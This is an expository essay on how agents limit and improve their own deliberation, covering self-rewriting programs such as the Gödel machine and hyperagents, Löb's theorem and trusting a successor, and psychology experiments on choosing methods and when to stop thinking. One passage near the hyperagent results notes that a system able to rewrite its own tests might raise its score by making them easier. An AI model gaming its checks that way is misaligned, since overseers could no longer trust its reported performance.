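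An agent with only two systems still needs some way to choose between them. A designer could fix this in advance too, for example by making the agent start the slow system whenever a problem is longer than a certain length. The agent would then respond to differences between problems without deliberating about which system to use. But if its longest procedure takes 9 minutes, it will fail at every problem that needs 20, however well it chooses among its procedures.

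## Agents that rewrite their own decision procedure

An agent whose longest procedure takes 9 minutes could solve a 20-minute problem if it could write itself a longer procedure. But its way of writing procedures might also be poor. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that adding another program to improve the first only moves the limitation up a level, and that repeating this step leads to an infinite regress. Computer scientists have tried to avoid this regress by making a single program responsible for every level, including itself.

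### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any learning algorithm, even a bad one. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the initial program itself. (This is not circular, since a program can print its own text.) The axioms also state the machine's goal as a utility function, typically

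u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life and E stands for the expected value. The utility function takes account of the time and resources that the proof search uses.

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many programs that write proofs, dividing its time among them as in Levin search. They can build proofs only from the axioms and valid inferences. Each can also write a "switchprog", a program that would change the machine's code.
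2. The searcher checks whether any of them has proved that running the current switchprog at some time t₁ has a higher utility than leaving the code alone and searching on.
3. If so, and if t₁ has not passed, the machine runs the switchprog, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine faces 1,000 bets on large numbers, and its primality test costs 10 dollars each time. It has found a switchprog that costs 50 dollars to run and cuts the cost of each test to 6 dollars. If it will never find a better test, switching saves 4,000 − 50 = 3,950 dollars. But suppose the machine can prove that after another 100 bets its search will find a 2-dollar test, whose switchprog also costs 50 dollars. Waiting for that test saves 900 × 8 − 50 = 7,150 dollars, so the machine should reject the 6-dollar test if adopting it means deleting the proof searcher. If the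 searcher would continue at the same speed, the machine should adopt the 6-dollar test now, because using it for the next 100 bets saves a further 100 × 4 − 50 = 350 dollars.

A Gödel machine does not know what its search will find, but it only has to prove whether switching now or searching on has the higher expected utility. Searching on includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber therefore proves that, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is better than waiting for another. He calls this global optimality, which suggests more than he proves, because the comparison leaves out programs that the present searcher would never find, even if they are much better.

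The same comparison covers the higher levels. A switch may change the searcher, so the switch's utility depends on all the later changes the new searcher would make. Schmidhuber concludes that all the levels are "collapsed into one". Each problem in Conlisk's series leaves out the cost of solving it, but Schmidhuber's u already includes that cost.

The machine can also prove that it should stop thinking. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine can prove that it should leave now and work out the details of the route later. In a world where the best policy is to press a lever as fast as possible forever, it might delete its proof searcher.

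### What the machine starts with

No proof justifies the machine's first proof search. The machine starts searching because its designer built it to, even if working on its task would have been better. The designer also chooses the programming language, as in any Levin search, and that choice determines which proofs the machine can find quickly.

Schmidhuber emphasises that the machine can modify all of its software. It may even replace its axioms or its utility function, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile according to the current ones. The designer's choices therefore still govern the machine after it rewrites the code that contained them. If the original utility function rewards the wrong thing, the machine has no reason to correct it.

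Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and with limited time the machine will miss many provable ones too. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. But people often improve a method by trying a change and seeing whether it helps. Zhang and colleagues call the Gödel machine impractical, and their own system tests changes instead of proving that they help.

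### Trusting a successor

Suppose a machine M₁ performs an action only after proving that the action is safe. It is considering whether to replace itself with M₂, a faster machine with the same axioms and the same rule. M₂ will find proofs that M₁ has not found, so M₁ can't check all of M₂'s actions in advance. M₁ needs a general guarantee that any action M₂ proves safe is safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that this is harder than accepting a single judgement, because M₁ has to affirm every judgement M₂ might make.

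Löb's theorem (1955) prevents M₁ from proving such a guarantee. For any statement φ, a proof system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" only if it can also prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can justify trust in its own proofs of a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If this system can prove L, then φ." If the system could prove L, it could also prove that L is provable, and from these it could prove φ. This reasoning can be carried out inside the system, so the system can prove that if L is provable, φ is provable too. If the system also trusts its own proofs of φ, meaning it can prove that if φ is provable, φ is true, then together these give "if L is provable, then φ", which is L itself. The system has now proved L,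 so it can also prove φ.

If M₁ could prove its guarantee for every action M₂ might take, it could immediately prove all those actions safe, including the dangerous ones. M₁ can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could trust only one with still weaker axioms. An agent that started with the strongest of ten grades of axioms would reach the weakest after nine replacements.

The Gödel machine has this problem too. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but if they are, the machine can't prove it from those axioms. It may still be able to prove that a limited rewrite is worthwhile, such as one that makes a subroutine twice as fast.

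Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that simple approaches to self-trust can fail in opposite ways. An agent may be unable to trust a rewritten version of itself, which they call the Löbian obstacle, or it may trust later versions so readily that it puts off an important task forever. Suppose an agent has to press a button but can do so on any day. Each morning it leaves the button alone because it trusts tomorrow's version to make sure the button gets pressed. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the agent never presses it.

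*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent, M₂, think but not act. M₂ sends its proofs to M₁, which checks each one before acting on it. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* similarly proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to every change, so that people can still prove things about a program that changes as it runs. Something has to check those proofs, and leaving the checker unchanged avoids having to trust a new one.

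### Trust without proof

Another way round the obstacle is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to modify itself.

The simplest result from Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, where a policy lists what it would do in every situation. If the agent's payoff depends only on its behaviour, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could have chosen the rewritten agent's behaviour in the first place. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation beforehand and never has to trust a later decision, whereas a real agent has to do new thinking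 when it meets a new situation.

Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses one action at a time. Suppose it will choose twice between a green button and a red one, without remembering its first choice. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to choosing green on the other occasion, it expects 10q dollars from green and 5(1 − q) from red. It will choose red whenever q is less than one third, although choosing green both times would earn more. Such an agent might want to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues can show that it will not if they assume that it never falls into such traps, but they call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

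*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers programs that use the arguments they have been given to estimate whether a statement is true, and revise the estimate when given a better argument. Such a program might raise its estimate when it learns that a good argument for the statement exists, before it is given that argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule out this form of self-trust. The program could still be wrong about how reliable its estimates are.

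### An outermost layer

Most models of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses agents that are part of their world. Such an agent has to use models that fit inside the world they describe and reason about itself as one more physical thing. A complete account of how well its thinking works in that world is probably too large for it to hold.

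Imagine a robot that uses most of its battery planning routes through a forest. It pauses to look for a faster method and soon finds one that halves the energy needed to plan each later route. The pause was worthwhile, but the robot may have had no good reason to expect that beforehand, so it writes a scheduler to decide when to do such research. The scheduler uses power too, so the robot looks for a better one and quickly finds it. It then improves its method of improving schedulers, and then its method of improving that method, and continues this way without moving for a week until its battery runs out.

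Each of the robot's projects resembled one that had succeeded. The robot couldn't use its past successes to decide when to stop, because it would have needed yet another method to judge whether the next project was similar enough. It had tested some of its methods against alternatives, but there was always one it had not tested. Whenever it tested that one, it relied on another method that was itself untested. Similarly, a hospital may review its operations, and every few years review how it carries out those reviews, but it probably has no procedure for checking the second kind of review.

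If asked why it spent the last hour on research, the robot might cite its scheduler, then the scheduler's record of saving power, then the method it used to measure the savings. Eventually it would have to cite something it had never tested. It could point out that the new route planner had already saved more power than the search for it used. That is good evidence that the past hour was worthwhile, but it does not show that another hour of research would save more power than it used.

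Justifying decisions also takes time. If an agent makes ten quick decisions a second and needs a minute to justify each one, an hour of decisions would take 600 hours to justify. The agent can save nearly all of this time by justifying the rule behind the decisions instead, provided the rule is simple enough to study and the agent's situation does not change too quickly. Justifying the whole policy is harder. The outermost layer affects everything the agent does, but the agent has few resources left to study it, so it is likely to understand that layer only crudely.

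An agent can judge its present way of thinking only by using it. It can still discover faults, just as a person who generally trusts their memory can learn from a diary that they often misremember dates. But it should not be too reassured if its methods seem sound by their own standards. A gambler who thinks every loss makes a win more likely, for example, can take a long run of losses as a reason to keep betting.

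### Replacing the series

The robot might not need a separate scheduler. If one decision procedure can handle any decision, it can also decide when to improve itself, and whatever it learns about making decisions will help at every level. This is a good reason not to build endless separate layers. But any procedure that works on many kinds of problem has parts that make small decisions, such as which memory to look up next. Running the whole procedure for each of these would restart Ryle's regress, so some parts have to make their decisions without running it.

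The layers could also form a loop. After the first few, each has much the same job of improving a program, so a third layer might improve both the second layer and itself. This replaces an infinite series with three layers, but the third still evaluates its replacements by its current standard. If that standard measures speed and ignores accuracy, the layer may accept a successor with the same flaw.

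An agent can be unable to examine both the rule that changes its decision procedure and the quick judgements that the procedure relies on. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a fixed rule for changing its neural network during training, which it cannot evaluate. Its search through possible moves also depends on the network's instant judgement of a position. Changing those judgements is more dangerous than changing the training rule, because it affects every search immediately, while a new rule doesn't alter the judgements until the next round of training. In people the two are harder to separate, because a gut feeling can determine which method someone uses.

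### A fixed core with a guarantee

A designer can also accept that the outermost layer is fixed and try to prove that it is good. One proposal divides the agent into a core, a learning algorithm that never changes, and an envelope, a computer on which the core can run programs. The core treats the envelope as a part of its surroundings that it knows a lot about from the start. It learns which programs are worth running the same way it learns anything else.

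The proof would bound the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses by not knowing at the start which of its hypotheses is true. If an agent's regret over N bets is at most 10√N dollars, it loses at most 100 dollars over 100 bets, or a dollar per bet. Over 10,000 bets it loses at most 1,000 dollars, or 10 cents per bet.

The core's hypotheses can each describe a single regularity, such as "this program is right about prime numbers at least 99% of the time", and leave everything else open. They don't have to describe the whole world, which would not fit inside the core. The core starts with simple regularities and uses the envelope to find and exploit more complicated ones, taking into account the resources this requires.

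Later work on "metacognitive agents" addresses which regret bound such a core should satisfy. A bound that left out the envelope would be too weak, because an agent that can run programs can often earn more reward than one that cannot. A bound that compared the agent with one that already knew the output of every program would be about as demanding as AIXI, and no real machine could meet it. The suggested bound therefore treats program outputs as something the agent is uncertain about and can investigate.

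This work also defines learning how to learn. Each hypothesis has its own starting probabilities for more detailed hypotheses. If the hypothesis is true, the agent must discover this and then learn nearly as well as if it had used those probabilities from the start. The definition could be circular, because a hypothesis can be about beliefs that programs represent, including beliefs about other programs. A fixed-point theorem shows that such hypotheses have a consistent interpretation.

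Irreversible mistakes are a separate difficulty, because an agent may not survive one to learn from it. In a simplified model, the agent studies programs that simulate its environment to learn which actions are safe, and only then experiments in the world.

These are definitions and sketches of results, not a working system. They show how a layer the agent never examines could be justified without another layer of the agent above it, because a mathematician can prove the bound once. But the bound would hold only if the world fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent may never be able to confirm this.

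### Systems that test their own rewrites

Schmidhuber and his colleagues built simpler self-modifying learners before he designed the Gödel machine. One of them, the success-story algorithm, occasionally reviewed the changes a program had made to itself and undid those that had not led to faster gains in reward. Zhang and colleagues cite 2022 work by Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber on neural networks that learn to improve their own learning.

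The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applied the idea to agents that write software. Each agent is a program built around a language model and edits its own code to produce new versions. The system tests the versions on programming tasks and stores them in an archive, from which it picks the parents of later versions. An agent can stay in the archive with a score below the best so far, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. The best agent's score rose from 0.140 to 0.380 on a set of 50 tasks and from 0.142 to 0.307 on the full benchmark.

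Editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so agents that become better programmers may also become better at improving themselves. Getting better at writing poetry would not have this effect. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the human-written mechanism that examines past results and produces an instruction for what to improve next.

Zhang and colleagues made this step editable. Each of their "hyperagents" is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself. They ran their system five times on two tasks together. One was to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on making it walk, but the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible.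 The median scores on the final tests were:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the initial meta agent held fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

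Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with a fixed meta agent, so the ability to edit the method of improvement seems to have helped. The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the difference, because the initial agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, and some of the later improvement was learning to use it. The gap is smaller on the robot task, which is more informative. The advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either task. In programming, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark, a gain similar to the original system's.

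The meta agents wrote themselves some useful tools, such as a record of past scores and a memory for lessons. One memory entry recorded that a recent change had made the agent accept 94% of papers and lowered its accuracy from 61% to 52%, and described stricter instructions to correct this.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the meta agents had learned something reusable on other tasks. They took meta agents that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, stopped them from changing further, and had them produce agents to grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the median gain in score was 0.630 when both the meta agent and the task agent came from the earlier runs, 0.620 when only the meta agent did, 0.100 when only the task agent did, and zero when neither did.

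Earlier experience mostly gave the meta agents a head start. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, those that began with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

The agents could not change the language model, the tasks, their scoring or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that hyperagents and similar systems mainly change the agent's decision procedure or how its program runs. It asks whether an agent could also develop the rest of its harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools and tasks.

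### Does an unexamined layer make an agent less general?

A fixed outer layer does not necessarily restrict what an agent can eventually work out. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates the parts of a self-improving system that can change from the resources it uses. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents' code and the archive can change, while the language model and the test results count as resources. If the resources are fixed and a program can use them, one unchanging program can simulate the whole process of self-modification. So an agent that rewrites itself cannot solve any problem that no fixed program could solve with the same resources. The same holds for a Gödel machine. Self-modification can still make an agent much faster, which matters a great deal when time is short.

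An agent's generality depends more on what its fixed layer contains than on whether it has one. A letter sorter that can only choose among its existing recognition methods will fail on a new alphabet. A sorter whose fixed core can write and run any program might learn the alphabet, although it could take a long time. Under the behavioural claim, generality depends only on how well an agent acts, so the second sorter could be highly general even though it never examines its core.

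The capacity claim is stricter because it requires an agent to be able to reason about any given layer when that is worthwhile. An agent can meet this requirement while always having an unexamined layer, provided it could examine that layer next. Similarly, someone who is counting always has a next number to reach, but could reach any given number with enough time. A Gödel machine comes close to meeting the requirement in principle, since its proofs can concern any part of its software. Hyperagents do not, because the rule for choosing parents is closed to them.

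The rule for choosing which agents become parents may matter. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's line of descendants is. Suppose one agent scores 40% and its descendants never pass 42%, while another scores 35% but has descendants that reach 60%. A rule based only on the agents' own scores would favour the first, although the second is the better parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers had to change the rule themselves, because the earlier systems could not revise how they chose parents.

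Being able to change everything could make an agent worse off. Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring fixed partly for safety and to make their experiments more stable. If a system could rewrite its own tests, it might raise its score by making them easier instead of getting better at the tasks.

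## How people limit their deliberation

People also improve how they decide, usually without being able to say what they changed. Psychologists have to infer a person's decision procedure from what the person chooses, how long they take and what information they look at first.

### Learning which method suits which problem

One early theory held that people choose a method by explicitly weighing its costs and benefits. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) points out that a full analysis would usually take longer than using the most accurate method, and could also start the regress. To avoid these problems, other psychologists proposed that people learn from rewards which method to use. In two of their models, SSL and RELACS, a person learns which method works best on average. In a third, SCADS, the person learns to associate methods with types of problem.

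Lieder and Griffiths keep the costs and benefits but replace the analysis with a quick prediction. In their model, a person uses visible features of a problem, such as the length of a list, to predict how much each method will earn and how long it will take. The person then compares the methods by

predicted reward − (value of a second) × predicted time,

where the value of a second is roughly what the person has been earning per second so far. If one method should earn 20 points in 5 seconds and another 12 points in 1 second, the slow method is better for someone who earns 1 point a second (15 against 11). The quick one is better for someone who earns 3 (9 against 5).

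Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights change after every outcome. Lieder and Griffiths estimate that a brain could do the calculation in a fraction of a second. The model includes a higher-order decision for each problem but no decision about how to make that one, because learning has already set the weights.

Lieder and Griffiths tested the model by teaching 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort, which sweeps back and forth swapping neighbours, is quick for lists that are short or nearly in order. Merge sort, which combines small sorted lists into larger ones, is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. They had timed 200 other people, half on each method, to find out how long each method takes.

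After 11 practice lists, the participants chose a method for each of 18 new lists, knowing that they would have to sort one of the lists by the method they had picked. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, but for only 30% of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27% of the short ones. Of the participants, 83% chose merge sort more often where it was better. The same was true in 70.5% of simulations of Lieder and Griffiths' model and 59% of simulations of a version of SCADS with categories designed for this experiment. The other versions of the rival models did not adapt.

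This is good evidence that people respond to the features of a problem when they choose a method. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so someone who had learned only which method was faster on average would have kept using it. The longest practice list had 32 numbers and the longest test list had 64, so the participants also had to apply what they had learned to lists longer than any they had practiced on.

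SSL, a simpler model of learning, fits some older data better than Lieder and Griffiths' model does. In an experiment that Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto published in 2006, people made 168 choices between investments. One group could identify the better investment from the most informative attribute alone, while the other had to combine several attributes. Both groups gradually moved towards the method that suited their problems. SSL fitted their choices with a mean squared error of 0.0018, against 0.0043 for Lieder and Griffiths' model. Lieder and Griffiths discount the difference because both models make the doubtful assumption that people used only two methods.

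Each group in that experiment faced only one kind of problem, so learning an average was enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2015) had already found that SSL and RELACS can explain how people adapt when all their problems are alike. They found, however, that a model that predicts performance from a problem's features can also explain how people switch between methods when problems vary.

Some psychologists hope to explain decisions with rules of thumb that do not require calculating values. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making and intersystem competition* raises much the same objection as Feeney, that people would still have to choose a rule. The sorting experiment suggests that people learn from experience when each rule works.

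### Learning how much to think

Lieder and Griffiths also tested whether people learn to think less when thinking isn't worth the time. They gave 100 people three four-minute rounds of choices between gambles. Participants could click to see possible payoffs, choose without looking, or skip to the next problem. A quarter of the problems gave about 1,000 points whatever participants chose. The best plan was to pick at random in those and skip all the others, because studying a gamble took time they could have used to reach the next 1,000-point problem.

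The participants moved towards this plan. They looked at at least one payoff in 37% of problems in the first round and 19% in the last. Their points per second rose significantly, while their points per decision did not change significantly. But they kept studying problems where they could win or lose up to 1,000 points, looking at an average of about three payoffs in each. The high stakes seem to have drawn their attention, even though they could have earned more points by spending that time on other problems.

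Boredom would also have led participants to look at fewer payoffs, so the next experiment made more thinking worthwhile. After two rounds in which small gambles were hardly worth studying, Lieder and Griffiths changed the mix so that small gambles were the only ones people could win. They analysed data from 144 people after excluding 57 who failed a check on what the gambles could pay. Between the first and last rounds after the change, the share of small gambles that people studied rose from 49% to 59%, and the average number of payoffs they looked at in each from about 5 to 6.4. In gambles they could only lose, people looked at fewer payoffs than before.

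Their average loss also fell, from 2.00 points a second to 1.16, but this is weaker evidence of better thinking. Participants could not skip problems in this experiment, and on most of them they could only lose points. Anyone who worked more slowly would therefore have lost less per second, even without using the extra time to think. The shift of attention from hopeless gambles to winnable ones is more convincing, because general slowness would not explain it.

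### Choosing what to look at next

A person planning a route has to decide which possibilities to consider, in what order, and when to stop. Psychologists have observed these decisions using a game in which a cartoon spider moves through a web. Each spot on the web holds a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, hidden until the player clicks on it. Each click also makes the player wait three seconds. The player can click as often as they like before choosing a route of three moves. Although there are only eight routes, the player can click in over 2.7 billion different sequences.

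The game is small enough for a computer to find the best clicking policy by treating each click as a computation in a metalevel Markov decision process. The psychologists compared this policy with the clicks of 95 people who each played 25 rounds. On average, people earned 0.92 points a round less than the best policy could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random. They gained about 84% of what the best choice of clicks could add over random clicking.

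That comparison doesn't show whether they clicked the right number of times. A person who dislikes waiting should click less, and the psychologists had no separate measure of how much each person disliked it. But they could examine when people stopped. The best policy mostly stops when one route is well ahead of the next best. People also stopped more often then, but the size of the lead influenced them much less than it should have. The total value of the best route influenced them too, as Simon's account of satisficing would suggest.

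In a second experiment, with 298 people, the psychologists varied where the large gains and losses could be. When these were all at the start of the paths, it was best to check the start of each path first. When they were all at the end, it was best to follow one path to its end before trying another. When they could be anywhere, it was best to continue along whichever path currently looked most promising. People mostly searched in the order that suited their version of the game, and no single rule of thumb could explain the behaviour of all three groups.

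People had a persistent habit of working forwards along the paths. A third experiment let 291 people click on any spot from the start. When the largest amounts were at the ends of the paths, most people looked there first. But when every spot was equally informative, they clicked 92% of the time on a spot they had already uncovered the way to, compared with 76% for the best policy. They lost very little by doing this. In a fourth experiment, 93 people planned a road trip by typing in the names of cities to see hotel prices. Only 7% of their searches skipped ahead, and they were more likely to skip ahead when it was more useful.

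These results are impressive but come from favourable conditions. Every amount the players uncovered stayed on the screen, and they got immediate feedback over many rounds. Someone planning a career has neither advantage. It is also unclear how the players came so close to the best policy, because the first game has more than four billion possible states of partial knowledge, too many for anyone to work through. The obvious shortcut, valuing each click as if it were the last, predicted people's clicks poorly. The players may have learned a better shortcut from experience, but nobody has explained how they could learn it so quickly.

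### Fredkin's paradox

The physicist Edward Fredkin noticed that the closer two options are in value, the harder it is to choose between them, and the less the choice matters. A person may therefore spend the most time on the least important decisions.

The amount that further thought could add does not simply fall as a choice becomes harder. Take a shopper whose first impression of the difference in value between two coats has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 6 dollars. If the shopper picks whichever coat seems better, the most that further thought could gain on average is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the true difference:

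| True difference | Chance that the first impression is wrong | Most that further thought could gain |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.04% | $0.01 |
| $10 | 5% | $0.48 |
| $5 | 20% | $1.01 |
| $1 | 43% | $0.43 |
| $0.10 | 49% | $0.05 |

The shopper rarely needs to think again when the difference is 20 dollars. If it is only 10 cents, the first impression is little better than a coin toss, but a mistake costs almost nothing. Further thought helps most when the difference is somewhere in between.

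The shopper can't look up the right row because they are still trying to find out the true difference. The natural response to Fredkin's paradox is to match the time spent on a decision to its importance. But the psychologist Gary Klein pointed out in 2001 that someone who wants to optimise must also work out how much effort optimising will take, which restarts the regress.

A simple rule can avoid most of this work. If the shopper has compared the coats for several minutes and neither is clearly ahead, the coats are probably about equally good. The shopper can therefore demand less and less evidence before choosing as time passes. *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs* shows theoretically that the amount of evidence a person requires should stay constant if they know the difference in value beforehand, and fall over time if they don't. The best amount also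 depends on what else the person could be doing.

Spending longer on close choices can be sensible. *The allocation of time in decision-making* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, 2009) presents a model in which a person's estimates of value are noisy and improve with time. Such a person should decide quickly when the options differ greatly in value and spend relatively more time when they are close. Chabris and colleagues asked people to make 27 choices between payments at different times, with real money at stake. The model explained 54% of the variation in average decision time across the choices.

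Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) start from a model in which people do not waste time on choices that hardly matter. They note two findings that seem to contradict it. People take longer to choose between lotteries of nearly equal value, and slower decisions are more often wrong. But a hard problem can make people both slow and inaccurate, so the second finding does not establish that they would have done better by deciding sooner.

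A better test is whether people adjust how long they deliberate when the incentives change, or whether someone else can improve their decisions by stopping them. Economists reported both tests in 2016. Participants had an incentive to save time for the problems where a good choice was worth most, but they did not respond to it, and they spent too long on problems where the options were close. Participants divided their time better when the economists cut them off after they had taken too long.

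The cut-off required no extra thought from the participants, yet this crude rule, set by someone else, worked better than their own judgement of when to stop. Lieder and Griffiths' participants learned to spend less time on unimportant gambles, but they were shown the range of payoffs for each problem before they looked at any details. People choosing between two nearly equal options usually get no such warning. They may be better at ignoring a choice that is obviously unimportant than at noticing, halfway through, that a choice doesn't matter.

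### Judging one's own judgement

Noticing that a choice is not worth more time is a form of monitoring. In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published a theory that divides thinking into an object level, such as searching memory for a name, and a meta-level that supervises the search. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) turn this theory into a step-by-step procedure, but they have not tested whether it works.

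One signal people use is the feeling of knowing, the sense that a forgotten name is within reach. Oh and Gobet describe a recent model of memory in which this feeling helps a person keep searching when success is likely and give up when it isn't. The feeling can guide the search directly, as in Thorstad's account of metacognition.

The feeling could be unreliable, so a person might also judge how far to trust it, then how far to trust that judgement, and so on. Each new level is useful only if it detects mistakes that the level below missed. Suppose someone takes a quiz and feels sure of 60 answers, of which 54 are right. They then pick out 10 of the 60 where they distrust their confidence. If 4 of those 10 are wrong, the second judgement is useful, because only 2 of the other 50 are wrong. If just 1 of the 10 is wrong, the second judgement has added nothing, because one in ten of all 60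 answers is wrong anyway.

Even a perfect second judgement could find only the 6 mistakes in this group. A third judgement could correct only the second's errors, so it would add little if the second is already good. If the second is no better than chance, a third might in principle identify which of its warnings are right, but the person would need another source of information to make it. An experimenter can look for the highest useful level by testing whether each extra judgement predicts mistakes better than those below it.

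### Reasoning about other people's reasoning

Games involve a different series of levels. A player may think about what an opponent will do, then about what the opponent expects the player to do, and so on. These levels concern other people's decisions rather than the player's own way of deciding, but the player still has to stop somewhere.

In one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If people guessed at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to do that picks 22. Another step gives 15, and further steps approach 0. If everyone reasoned perfectly and knew that everyone else did, they would all choose 0.

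Real players usually stop much sooner. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran such games in the 1990s, many first guesses were close to 33 or 22, which correspond to one and two steps of reasoning.

Stopping early is often the right choice in this game. If 30 of 100 players guess 50, 40 guess 33, 20 guess 22 and 10 guess 0, the average is 32.6. Two-thirds of that is about 21.7, so the players who guessed 22 win. The ten who followed the argument to 0 lose because they expected too much of the others. A guess of 22 therefore doesn't show how far a player can reason. The player may not have thought past the second step, or may have understood the whole series and correctly predicted that most people would not.

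The economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta have modelled both the limits on a player's own reasoning and the player's beliefs about the opponents. In their model, a player takes another step of reasoning only if the step is worth more than the effort. Suppose the first three steps would raise a player's chance of winning by 5, 6 and 2 percentage points and require effort worth $0.50, $1 and $1.50. With a prize of $20, the steps are worth $1, $1.20 and $0.40, so the player stops after two. With a prize of $100, the third step is worth $2, so the player takes it too.

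Raising the prize should therefore lead to deeper reasoning, at least for players who had stopped because of the effort. Learning that the other players are experts may instead lead a player to choose a lower number without becoming better at reasoning. An experimenter who varies both the prize and the opponents can begin to separate the two explanations of a guess of 22.

Like Baumol and Quandt's formula, the model would lead back to the regress if players had to work out the value of each step before taking it. It makes more sense as a description of when people stop deliberating.

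### Can a hidden cost explain any behaviour?

Lieder and Griffiths call a way of thinking resource-rational if it makes the best use of a person's limited time and mental resources. Critics object that nobody can observe how much effort a thought takes, so a theorist can assume whatever amount makes the observed behaviour look optimal.

The objection is correct about any single decision. Suppose someone can look up facts before choosing, and the first four would improve the choice by 8, 4, 2 and 1 cents. If the person looks up two, any cost between 2 and 4 cents per fact makes that the best place to stop. If they look up three, any cost between 1 and 2 cents per fact makes that the best place instead.

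The theorist has less freedom to choose a cost when it must also explain a second decision. If the facts in another problem are worth 9, 7, 5 and 1 cents, a person whose cost is between 2 and 4 cents should look up exactly three. If that person looks up only one, no fixed cost can explain both decisions. The psychologists who studied the spider game ran this kind of test. They estimated each person's cost per click from part of the data and used it to predict the rest. Across four experiments, the optimal policy predicted behaviour better than combinations of known rules of thumb in seven of eight versions of the task, although the combinations had more adjustable settings.

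It is better still to measure the time or effort a method takes separately from people's choices. Lieder and Griffiths did this in the sorting experiment by timing other people using each method, so they could say which method was faster for a list before they saw what anyone chose.

The objection is more serious when researchers add a penalty for mental effort to a model after its prediction has failed. People in the spider game worked forwards more than the optimal policy did, and adding a preference for working forwards greatly improved the predictions. The psychologists suggested that thinking about a plan out of order takes extra mental effort. This is plausible, since people usually discover what is possible by imagining one step after another. But so far the main evidence for the extra effort is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring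 whether people take longer, or make more mistakes, when they have to imagine a plan backwards.

A defender of resource-rationality could explain why people spend too long on near-ties by suggesting that the effort of keeping track of the time might outweigh the wasted minutes. The cut-off would then have helped because the economists kept track of the time for their participants. If that explanation failed, the defender could propose that deciding whether to keep track of the time also takes effort. These explanations could continue without end, like the levels of the regress, so each one needs some evidence of its own.

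## How language models limit their reasoning

Psychologists have to infer how much effort a thought takes, but anyone who runs a language model can count the tokens it writes, each of which is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the tokens in those steps are its reasoning tokens. Each one costs money to compute and makes the user wait a little longer.

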